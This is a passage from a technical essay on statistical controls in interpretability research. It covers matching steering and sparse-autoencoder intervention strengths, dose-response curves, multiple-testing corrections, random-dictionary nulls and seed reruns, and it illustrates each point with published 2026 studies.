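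| Angle between h and h′ | Yes | Nothing about the response |
| KL divergence of the output | No | Any effect of content on how much the output changes overall |
| Change in the target behavior | No | The effect that the study set out to measure |

At the layer where the researcher intervenes, the first three measures depend only on the activation and the edit. The size of the change at later layers is already part of the network's response. The last two measures are results of the intervention, so matching on them carries the same risk as matching features on a consequence of their content. If a researcher strengthens a random direction until it changes sentiment as much as the sentiment direction does, the comparison can no longer show which direction affects sentiment more, though it can still show which does more damage to the network's other behavior.

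Even the first three can disagree. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares two edits of the same length δ, one that multiplies the activation by 1 ± δ/‖h‖ and one that rotates it. For an activation of length 40 and an edit of length 12, scaling changes the length to 28 or 52 without changing the direction, while rotation turns the activation by about 17 degrees and keeps its length at 40.

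### When the measure decides the verdict

In the EEG study described earlier, *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, the choice of measure reversed the conclusion. The study compared how much the latents' firing frequencies changed after removing the alpha rhythm and after a sham edit, in 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth. The sham removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz, where the signal is much weaker, so removing alpha changed the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as the sham did, depending on the dataset.

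For the main comparison, the researchers weakened the larger edit in each recording until both edits distorted the signal equally. They also tried leaving the edits at their original strength and dividing each response by the size of its edit.

| Comparison | Mean ratio of alpha to sham | Combinations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength edits | 7.33 | 27 of 27 |
| Edits matched on distortion | 1.42 | 19 of 27 |
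| Response divided by the change in the signal | 1.32 | 17 of 27 |
| Response divided by the spectral energy removed | 0.28 | 0 of 27 |

By the last measure, the latents respond less to alpha than to the sham. The result reverses because energy grows with the square of amplitude. Removing alpha changed the signal 8.3, 6.1 and 3.4 times as much as the sham did in the three datasets, and it took out about 57, 35 and 12 times as much energy, close to the squares of those ratios. One divisor is therefore roughly the square of the other.

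Dividing the response by the change in the signal is correct if the response is proportional to that change, and dividing by energy is correct if it is proportional to the change squared. Suppose the response is proportional to the change, the latents are equally sensitive to both bands, and the alpha edit is five times as large as the sham edit. The raw ratio of the alpha response to the sham response is then 5. Dividing by the change in the signal gives a ratio of 1, but dividing by energy gives 0.2, which wrongly suggests that the latents are more sensitive to the sham band.

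Matching the edits themselves requires no such assumption, so the ratio of 1.42 is the best evidence of the four. But in one dataset, matching typically meant shrinking the alpha edit to 12% of its full strength, so the result provides little evidence about removing the rhythm completely. The comparison also uses only one sham band, and the ratio varied by model, from 1.02 for DINOv3 to 1.81 for the EEG model REVE.

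*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* reports a similar reversal in a language model, comparing an SAE's rarest latents with equally rare latents from an untrained SAE. Ablating the trained latents changed the output 0.68 times as much as ablating the untrained ones, measured by KL divergence, but 1.69 times as much per unit of edit length. Both 95% intervals excluded 1. Dividing by length probably corrects too little, because KL divergence grows with roughly the square of a small edit's length. Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, and dividing by length still leaves it about twice as large.

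### Angle and norm in steering

Steering at a fixed strength changes both the angle and the length of an activation, by amounts that depend on the token. In the earlier example, suppose the activation has length 40. Adding 12 units along the sentiment direction turns it by about 15 degrees and lengthens it to 45. Adding 12 units along the random direction turns it by about 16 degrees and lengthens it to 42.

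Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied changes in an activation's direction and length separately. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on activations from seven language models. Probes did almost as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length were near chance.

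They then steered each token until its activation had a chosen cosine similarity with the concept direction. One method added a multiple of the direction and let the activation grow in length. An activation that starts perpendicular to the direction has to grow by 40% to reach a cosine of 0.7 this way. The other method rotated the activation and kept its length. At high cosines, rotation harmed the models' general abilities more and raised their perplexity more, meaning the models predicted ordinary text less well.

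To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the cosine at 0.7 and made the rotated activations 20% longer. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered concepts stayed within about 2.5 points. A control that matches the target's angle but not its final length could therefore produce worse text for reasons unrelated to the concept. Matching both angle and length is safer, at least at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one layer in each model, so the relative effects of angle and length may differ at other layers.

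### Matching on the output

Edits of equal length and angle can still disrupt a network very differently, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, express this with an approximation for small edits. If a unit vector v has strength c, the KL divergence of the output is about

½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.02 for a target and 0.005 for a control. To reach a KL divergence of 0.1, the target needs a strength of about 3.2 and the control about 6.3. At equal lengths, the control would disrupt the output only a quarter as much.

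Luo and colleagues chose each direction's strength on neutral prompts unrelated to the behavior under study, so that the behavior played no part in the matching. The choice of neutral prompts matters because a direction that hardly affects them gets a high strength, and may have a large effect on the test prompts only because of that strength.

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B agree less with users' mistakes, and it shifted the model's preference between answers by 4.23 logits. The 320 isotropic directions with matched KL divergence shifted it by 1.12 logits on average, and none reached 4.23. For another null, they made 320 directions by randomly swapping which example in each training pair counted as positive. Four of these shifted the preference more than the tested direction did, giving a corrected p-value of 0.016, above the 0.01 threshold they had set in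 advance.

All four directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the target. If the differences within training pairs lie mostly along one axis, swapping examples still gives a direction near that axis, with either sign. About a quarter of the swapped directions had a cosine above 0.5. Matching the interventions' strength therefore did not make this null independent of the target. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the p-value.

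Sometimes the choice of strength measure hardly matters. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behavior, while norm-matched, shuffled-label and KL-matched controls all had average effects close to zero.

### Two versions of the same SAE edit

Matching on the output of the test prompts themselves is riskier. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches this way to compare two methods of deciding how active each latent is. One uses the SAE's encoder, and the other keeps the same active latents but refits their strengths to rebuild the activation as closely as possible.

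Zhang and colleagues took pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects and patched a few grammar-related latents from one sentence into the other. They measured the shift in the model's preference between "is" and "are". On 140 inputs in Gemma-2-9B, the effects of the encoder's edit and the refitted edit differed by 0.126 logits on average, and the model's preferred answer differed in 7 cases. They then rescaled each refitted edit until its KL divergence equaled that of the encoder's edit. This reduced the average gap to 0.012 logits and the number of disagreements to 1.

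Most of the original disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in intervention strength. The disagreement was already small compared with the typical effect on these sentences, about 3.9 logits. The 140 inputs exclude pairs for which matching failed, and one of the four sentence types had too few pairs left to meet the study's own requirement.

The matching may also have forced the agreement. If "is" and "are" were the only possible next words, two edits that pushed the model the same way with equal KL divergence would have to give the same logit difference, whatever the latents represented. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the matching but left both answer words out of the KL calculation. On 304 new inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 0.181 logits with edits of equal length, 0.021 with equal KL divergence, and 0.029 with the answer words left out. Including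 the answer words therefore seems to explain little of the agreement in this test, although related words such as "was" and "were" remained in the calculation. In a test with "himself" and "herself", however, matching without the answer words gave an average gap of 0.139 logits, larger than the 0.089 with no matching.

A difference that remains after this kind of matching is more informative than a tie. Zhang and colleagues also weakened an edit to six grammar latents until its KL divergence equaled that of an edit to six random latents. The grammar edit still shifted the preference by 0.730 logits, compared with 0.098 for the random edit. This result covers only one random group and the 25 of 34 inputs that they could match, and the edits were too weak to change any answer.

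### Dose–response curves

Comparing target and control interventions at one strength supports a conclusion only at that strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified language model that most words become more likely as steering gets stronger, peak, and then become less likely. The strength at which they peak depends on the prompt. The probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. Tests on eleven language models supported these predictions. A comparison at a single strength could therefore test the target near its peak and the control well before its peak.

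The ratio of the target's effect to the control's can depend on the steering strength, so it is better to compare their effects across a range of strengths than at just one. Suppose the effect of steering at strength α is α²/(α² + m²), with m = 5 for the target and m = 10 for the control. At strength 5, the effects are 50% and 20%, so the target looks 2.5 times as effective. At strength 20, they are 94% and 80%, so it looks only about 1.2 times as effective. Both have the same maximum effect, or efficacy, but the control needs twice the strength to reach half of it. Pharmacologists call the dose that gives half the maximum effect the EC50, and they would call the target more potent because its EC50 is lower.

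*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) used such curves to compare the effect of steering a model in ordinary chat and while it used tools. In all five cases that could be scored, steering had more effect with tools at some strengths and less at others. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 10.05 down to 0.84. The EC50s, 33.0 in chat and 20.6 with tools, described the difference more clearly.

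Fitted curves can also mislead. In OLMo-2-7B, one steering effect rose to 0.995 at strength 30, then fell to about zero at strength 43 as the text became incoherent. The fitted curve placed the EC50 at 37, beyond the collapse. This suggested that the model needed a much higher strength with tools than in chat, but the strength at which the effect first passed one half was lower with tools. Pinto excluded this case.

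When no single way of matching strength is clearly right, researchers should measure the target and every control at several strengths. Pinto's rule is to use at least five, spanning at least a fourfold range that includes the EC50. For ablation, they can vary the fraction t of the projection removed, using h − t(h·v)v. They can plot the effect against edit length and, separately, against KL divergence on neutral prompts. If the target's curve lies above the controls' on both plots, the result does not depend on which measure is right. Many random directions will never reach a meaningful EC50, so it is better to compare the largest effect each produces before the text breaks down.

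### Choosing where to measure

A latent can fire at hundreds of tokens, and researchers commonly ablate it at the token where it fires most strongly. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* points out that this token depends on the SAE, so researchers who compare two SAEs this way often measure them on different words.

To show this, the study trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same random starting point, changing one training choice in each, so that each latent started as the same direction in all six. Two SAEs agreed on a latent's strongest token only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random choices among the tokens where it fired. For matched latents in SAEs released by Google, agreement was between 30% and 48%. Agreement between the six SAEs fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the text sample grew sixteenfold, because more text added more candidate tokens.

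The remedy is to measure each latent at the same tokens in every SAE, using tokens where it fires in all of them. The study ranked candidate tokens by the latent's lowest activation across the six SAEs. It then calculated how much of the variation in ablation effects came from the same latent seeming to matter more in one SAE than in another. Using the same tokens reduced this share from 7.6% to about zero in Gemma-2-2B and from 11.9% to 2.4% in Gemma-3-1B.

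The ranking favors tokens on which the SAEs agree, which could exaggerate the improvement. With a rule designed to avoid this, the share stayed near zero in Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Only 55% and 35% of the latents had enough shared tokens to be included, so the remedy cannot be applied to every latent. In another analysis, the choice of token accounted for 67% of the variation in a latent's measured effect, which supports averaging over several tokens.

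The same problem affects targets and controls from a single SAE. A sentiment latent may fire most strongly in reviews and a cooking latent in recipes, and the next word may be easier to disrupt in one kind of text than in the other. Researchers could ablate both latents at the same tokens, provided both are active there, or use different tokens matched on how predictable the next word is. They should also leave out the special token at the start of the text. Its activation is so unusual that including it changed the explained variance of one Gemma SAE from 0.863 to −3.5.

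When an edit covers many tokens, a fair comparison has to match strength and position together. In the test with "himself" and "herself", the two versions of Zhang and colleagues' edit pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.998) but distributed their length differently across the tokens. On the 24 inputs where every method worked, matching the total length left a gap of 0.085 logits, matching KL divergence left a gap of 0.047, and matching the length separately at each token left a gap of 0.012.

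## Repeating the search and the training inside the baseline

A comparison between edits of equal strength at the same tokens can still be unfair if a researcher found one of the features by searching. Suppose a researcher tests all 16,384 latents of an SAE for a link to sentiment, picks the strongest one and compares it with a single random latent. The chosen latent would probably show a stronger link even if no latent had anything to do with sentiment, because it was picked as the strongest of 16,384 and the control was picked without a search. A fair baseline has to include the same search.

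### Testing thousands of latents

If no latent is linked to sentiment, each still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. About 819 of the 16,384 latents would fall below that threshold, and the smallest p-value would typically be around 0.00006.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most 5% however the latents are correlated. The drawback is that simulated nulls then require a lot of computation. A Monte Carlo p-value from B null draws can't fall below 1/(B + 1), so each latent would need at least 327,679 draws to have any chance of passing.

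Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer latents. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16,384, the next with 0.05/16,383 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With this many latents, the threshold barely changes unless thousands of them pass.

A researcher who only wants a list of promising latents can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most 0.05 × j/16,384, and accepts the first j latents. Suppose 400 latents have p-values of 0.001 or less. Chance alone would produce about 16 such latents, or 4% of the list, so all 400 pass. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. A stricter version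 allows any dependence, but with 16,384 tests it divides the p-value limits by about 10.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with artificial copies of the latents, called knockoffs. Each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original but no link of its own to the labels. A latent passes if it predicts the labels clearly better than its copy. Of 512 latents in Pythia-70M, 129 passed for sentiment at a false discovery rate of 10%, so on average no more than about 13 of them should be false discoveries. The method assumed that latents follow a normal distribution, which may fit badly because latents are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concluded that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a latent can carry signal and still fail the test.

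### Searching inside the null

A researcher can include the search in the null by shuffling the labels, computing the statistic for every latent, and recording only the largest value. Doing this 99 times gives 99 null maxima. If the maximum under the real labels is larger than all of them, the strongest latent has p = 0.01. This takes 99 shuffles instead of hundreds of thousands.

Each shuffle applies to all the latents at once, so the null keeps the correlations between them. A hundred near-copies of one latent therefore raise the null maximum barely more than a single latent would, whereas Bonferroni counts them as a hundred tests. The statistic has to be on a common scale, such as a difference in means divided by its standard error, or the latents with the largest activations will produce nearly every maximum.

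The same rule applies to any other choice a researcher makes by looking at results, such as the layer or the steering strength. Kirtane and Huang followed it by tuning their random vectors the same way as their language vectors.

Another option is to select a latent on one half of the data and test it on the other. The best of 16,384 unrelated latents would typically be about 4 standard errors above zero on the data used to select it, but its expected value on new data is zero. Halving the data reduces precision, so a real effect of 6 standard errors on all the data becomes about 4.2 on half of it. But because only one test remains, the one-sided threshold falls from about 4.5 standard errors to 1.6. The two halves must be independent, so all tokens from a review should go in the same half.

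Researchers can also make unplanned choices after seeing the test data. To prevent this, *PhysSAE* wrote its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code. It stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training any of the networks used to test the predictions.

### The best match among random directions

Comparing two SAEs also involves a search. To check whether a latent reappears in a second SAE, researchers usually take the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any of the second SAE's. Even a set of random decoder directions will contain one fairly close to the latent's.

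How close follows from a short calculation. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random unit vector has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and is roughly normal when d is large. The probability that it exceeds t is therefore at most about e^(−dt²/2). Among m random vectors, the expected number above t is at most about m·e^(−dt²/2), which equals 1 when

t = √(2 ln m / d).

For d = 768 and m = 24,576, ln m is 10.1, so t is √(20.2/768), or about 0.16. A single random cosine is typically about 0.036, so the best match is more than four times as large. The formula slightly overstates the maximum, which is closer to 0.15. If researchers ignore the sign of the cosine, each vector has two chances to match and the formula gives 0.17. The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of vectors. With the same 24,576 vectors in 128 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.40.

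In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a more precise version of this null, which predicted the similarity of simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03%. Liu then used it to judge SAEs trained from different seeds, measuring their similarity by mean maximum cosine similarity, the cosine similarity between each latent and its best match, averaged over all latents.

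On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when their decoder directions were no more similar across seeds than those of random dictionaries. The similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same pattern when compute was limited. Reconstruction had apparently converged, but decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but similarity in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latents.

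Liu found that SAEs on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but they were not necessarily more reproducible than the SAEs on the arithmetic model, because the chance levels differ. The SAEs on the 128-dimensional arithmetic model had a similarity of 0.73, which was 2.44 times chance. Chance was therefore 0.30, and even identical dictionaries, with a similarity of 1, would reach only 3.3 times chance. For an SAE with 4,096 latents in Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, chance would be about 0.12, so 4.5 times chance would be a similarity of only 0.54. Reporting the raw similarity next to the chance level lets readers compare the two models correctly.

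A random dictionary also can't account for similarity created by the training procedure. When Liu reset inactive latents during training, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below the level seen without resets. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure. A suitable null for this spike would apply the same resets to SAEs trained on data without features.

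The null must also use the same matching rule as the real comparison. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean maximum cosine, the fraction of latents whose best match exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count based on one-to-one pairing. One-to-one pairing lowers the chance level because two latents cannot share a partner. *PhysSAE* therefore ran its one-to-one pairing on two random dictionaries of the same size.

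Many latents may have no match in another seed's SAE, even when matching is far above chance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of latents with a match fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Chance cannot explain the decline, because chance matches become more likely as the dictionary grows.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latents that don't reappear have little individual effect on the network, and that most of them respond to rare surface forms. But some of them together span a subspace that does reappear. Suppose a concept occupies a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with two perpendicular latents, and another with the same two latents rotated by 45 degrees within the plane. The highest cosine between a latent from one SAE and a latent from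 the other is then only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. A claim about the plane should therefore be tested on the plane, with random planes as the null.

### The best pair of layers

Gröger and colleagues show that comparing two networks by their most similar pair of layers tends to give deeper networks higher scores. With M pairs of layers and no real similarity, the expected maximum score can exceed the average by an amount proportional to √(ln M).

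Correcting each pair of layers separately does not account for picking the highest score. Two networks with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs, and about 819 of them would exceed their own 95% thresholds by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected pairs separately in unrelated simulated networks, the highest corrected score still grew with depth. It stopped growing when they instead built the baseline from the highest score across all pairs in each permutation.

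*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with 1,024 captioned images and 500 permutations for each pair. Each permutation used one shuffle for all the layers of a network. Separate shuffles would break the correlations between layers, so the null would have more independent chances at a high score and its maximum would be too high.

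With 500 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. A Bonferroni correction for 204 comparisons would require p-values below 0.00025, so no comparison could have passed. You et al. instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which can count a p-value of 0.002 as significant if at least nine comparisons have p-values that low, and all 204 pairs passed.

The results of You and colleagues also cast doubt on Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that the convergence is limited to local neighborhoods. You and colleagues added a score based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and measured the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. This score rose with model size much as neighbor overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Requiring linked inputs to be similar distances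 apart in both networks weakened both scores at about the same rate. You and colleagues infer that networks converge much more on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, than on the distances between them.

The correlation is weaker evidence for the global part than it appears, because the tree score partly measures the same thing as neighbor overlap. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join nearest neighbors. Scoring only the links between inputs that are not close neighbors would test global structure better.

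### What changes between seeds

Researchers often rerun an analysis with several random seeds to check whether a finding holds up, but the seed can control different things. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, argue that studies of fine-tuning rarely compare their findings with the variation between training runs. As a sign of the problem, they cite a case where the strongest of 146 significant latents ranked first in only one of five seeded runs.

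The original study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), used its seeds to generate five different sets of 300 prompts and kept GPT-2 small and the SAE fixed. The case therefore shows how a ranking of latents depends on the sample of prompts, but it does not measure variation in training.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for latents that fire differently when GPT-2 fails to correctly complete prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model failed on 61 of the 300 prompts. After Holm's correction for 24,576 tests, 146 latents differed significantly between failures and successes. The latent with the largest standardized difference, 2.93, had the automatic label "cryptographic keys". It fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the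 45 prompts with that object.

The next two latents had differences of 2.90 and 2.89. The usual formula gives each value a standard error of about 0.19, so the order of the top few is close to arbitrary. The claim that one particular latent was the best did not replicate, although the latents that came first with the other four seeds were all among the top five in the original ranking. The model's high failure rate on "the keys" did replicate, at between 75% and 93% for every seed.

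Holm's correction also made the findings look more numerous than they were. Among the 255 prompts without "the keys", only 5 latents were significant. Part of the drop occurred because only 19 failures were left, but most of the 146 latents probably reflected the same fact about one word. Ablating the strongest latent on the 45 prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two, so it did not appear to cause the failures.

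The most important source of variation depends on the claim. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the main estimate for one small model was 0.026. Its 95% interval was 0.023 to 0.030 when it reflected only the choice of documents, and 0.016 to 0.037 when it reflected the choice of SAE seed. Chanin measured a third source of variation by rerunning a benchmark on one fixed SAE.

### Reruns as a null for fine-tuning

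To claim that fine-tuning changed a feature, a researcher has to rerun the fine-tuning itself with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes reruns of the same training as the result of "doing nothing at all", because any difference between them comes from chance. In that study, the variation between runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually report for a single model's score.

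Comparing two models that have no fine-tuning difference is a weaker check. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports such a test for a method of finding latents specific to one of two models. The latents' scores were all between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the neutral value of 0.5. This shows that the method does not find differences where none exist, but a real difference could still vary from one training run to the next.

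Chen and colleagues built a null from reruns. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct examples, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They then ran 500 passages of general text through each model, paired every SAE latent from layer 14 with every one from layer 22, and scored each pair by how strongly the two fired together. The 10,000 strongest pairs formed the model's graph. The distance between two graphs is the fraction of their distinct pairs that appear in only one of them.

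| Training | Distance between two runs | Distance from the original model | Runs farther from the original than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
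| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT on Qwen replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs, but two SFT runs also differed from each other in about 180. A study with a single run might have attributed all 300 replacements to SFT. SFT still changed clearly more pairs than differed between reruns, and this excess appeared again in Llama. It also appeared when Chen and colleagues used random directions instead of the SAE, with the GRPO runs as the null. Detecting the change therefore does not require learned features, although naming the latents involved does.

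The average distance between two SFT runs is 17.8 standard deviations below the distance from the original model. This gap is little evidence of significance because it comes from only four runs. The null hypothesis treats the original model as one more run, which makes five models. At most one of the five can be farther from all the others than any two of the others are from each other. Under the null, each model is equally likely to be that one, so p can be as high as 1/5. In general, k runs give a bound of 1/(k + 1), and the larger number of pairs between runs does not lower it. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and all 20 were farther from the original than any two were from each other, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048.

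Comparing two kinds of training takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved farther from the original model than any of the four DPO runs. Eight runs can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and two of these put the four largest distances in the same group, so p = 2/70, or about 0.029. But the SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the gap can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

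The baseline also has to be run on the same hardware as the result it is compared with. Chen and colleagues first found that none of the DPO runs stood out at 12 steps, two did at 29 and four did at 60, which seemed to be an effect of longer training. They then discovered they had built some of the graphs on different types of GPU. Rebuilding the original model's graph on another type, without any training, moved it by 0.037, as much as rerunning SFT did. When they built every graph on the same type, the pattern disappeared, and they withdrew the claim.

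If tiny numerical differences can move the graph by 0.037, a smaller but real change from GRPO could easily go undetected. The model had certainly changed, since its accuracy on the function-calling task rose from 53% to about 89%. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result a non-detection and do not claim that GRPO left the graph unchanged.

Reruns cannot replace a comparison with the original model. In the GRPO model, 1% of the active latents at layer 22 received 42.9% of the graph's total weight, compared with the 33.0% expected when the weights were shuffled among the pairs. The figure for the original model was 42.7%, but someone who had examined only the GRPO model could have attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning.

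For a claim about a single latent, the direction in which it changes can be stronger evidence than how far it changes. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on polite replies, finds the latent whose average activation rose most, and then trains five new models with different seeds. If each new run is equally likely to raise or lower that latent's average activation, the chance that all five raise it is 1/32, or about 0.031. The first run doesn't count, because the researcher used it to choose the latent.

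Five increases would show that this fine-tuning raises the latent's activation, but any fine-tuning might raise it. To link the change to politeness, the researcher could train four models on polite replies and four on neutral replies of similar length, with the same settings. If, as predicted, the latent is more active in every model trained on polite replies than in any model trained on neutral ones, p = 1/70.
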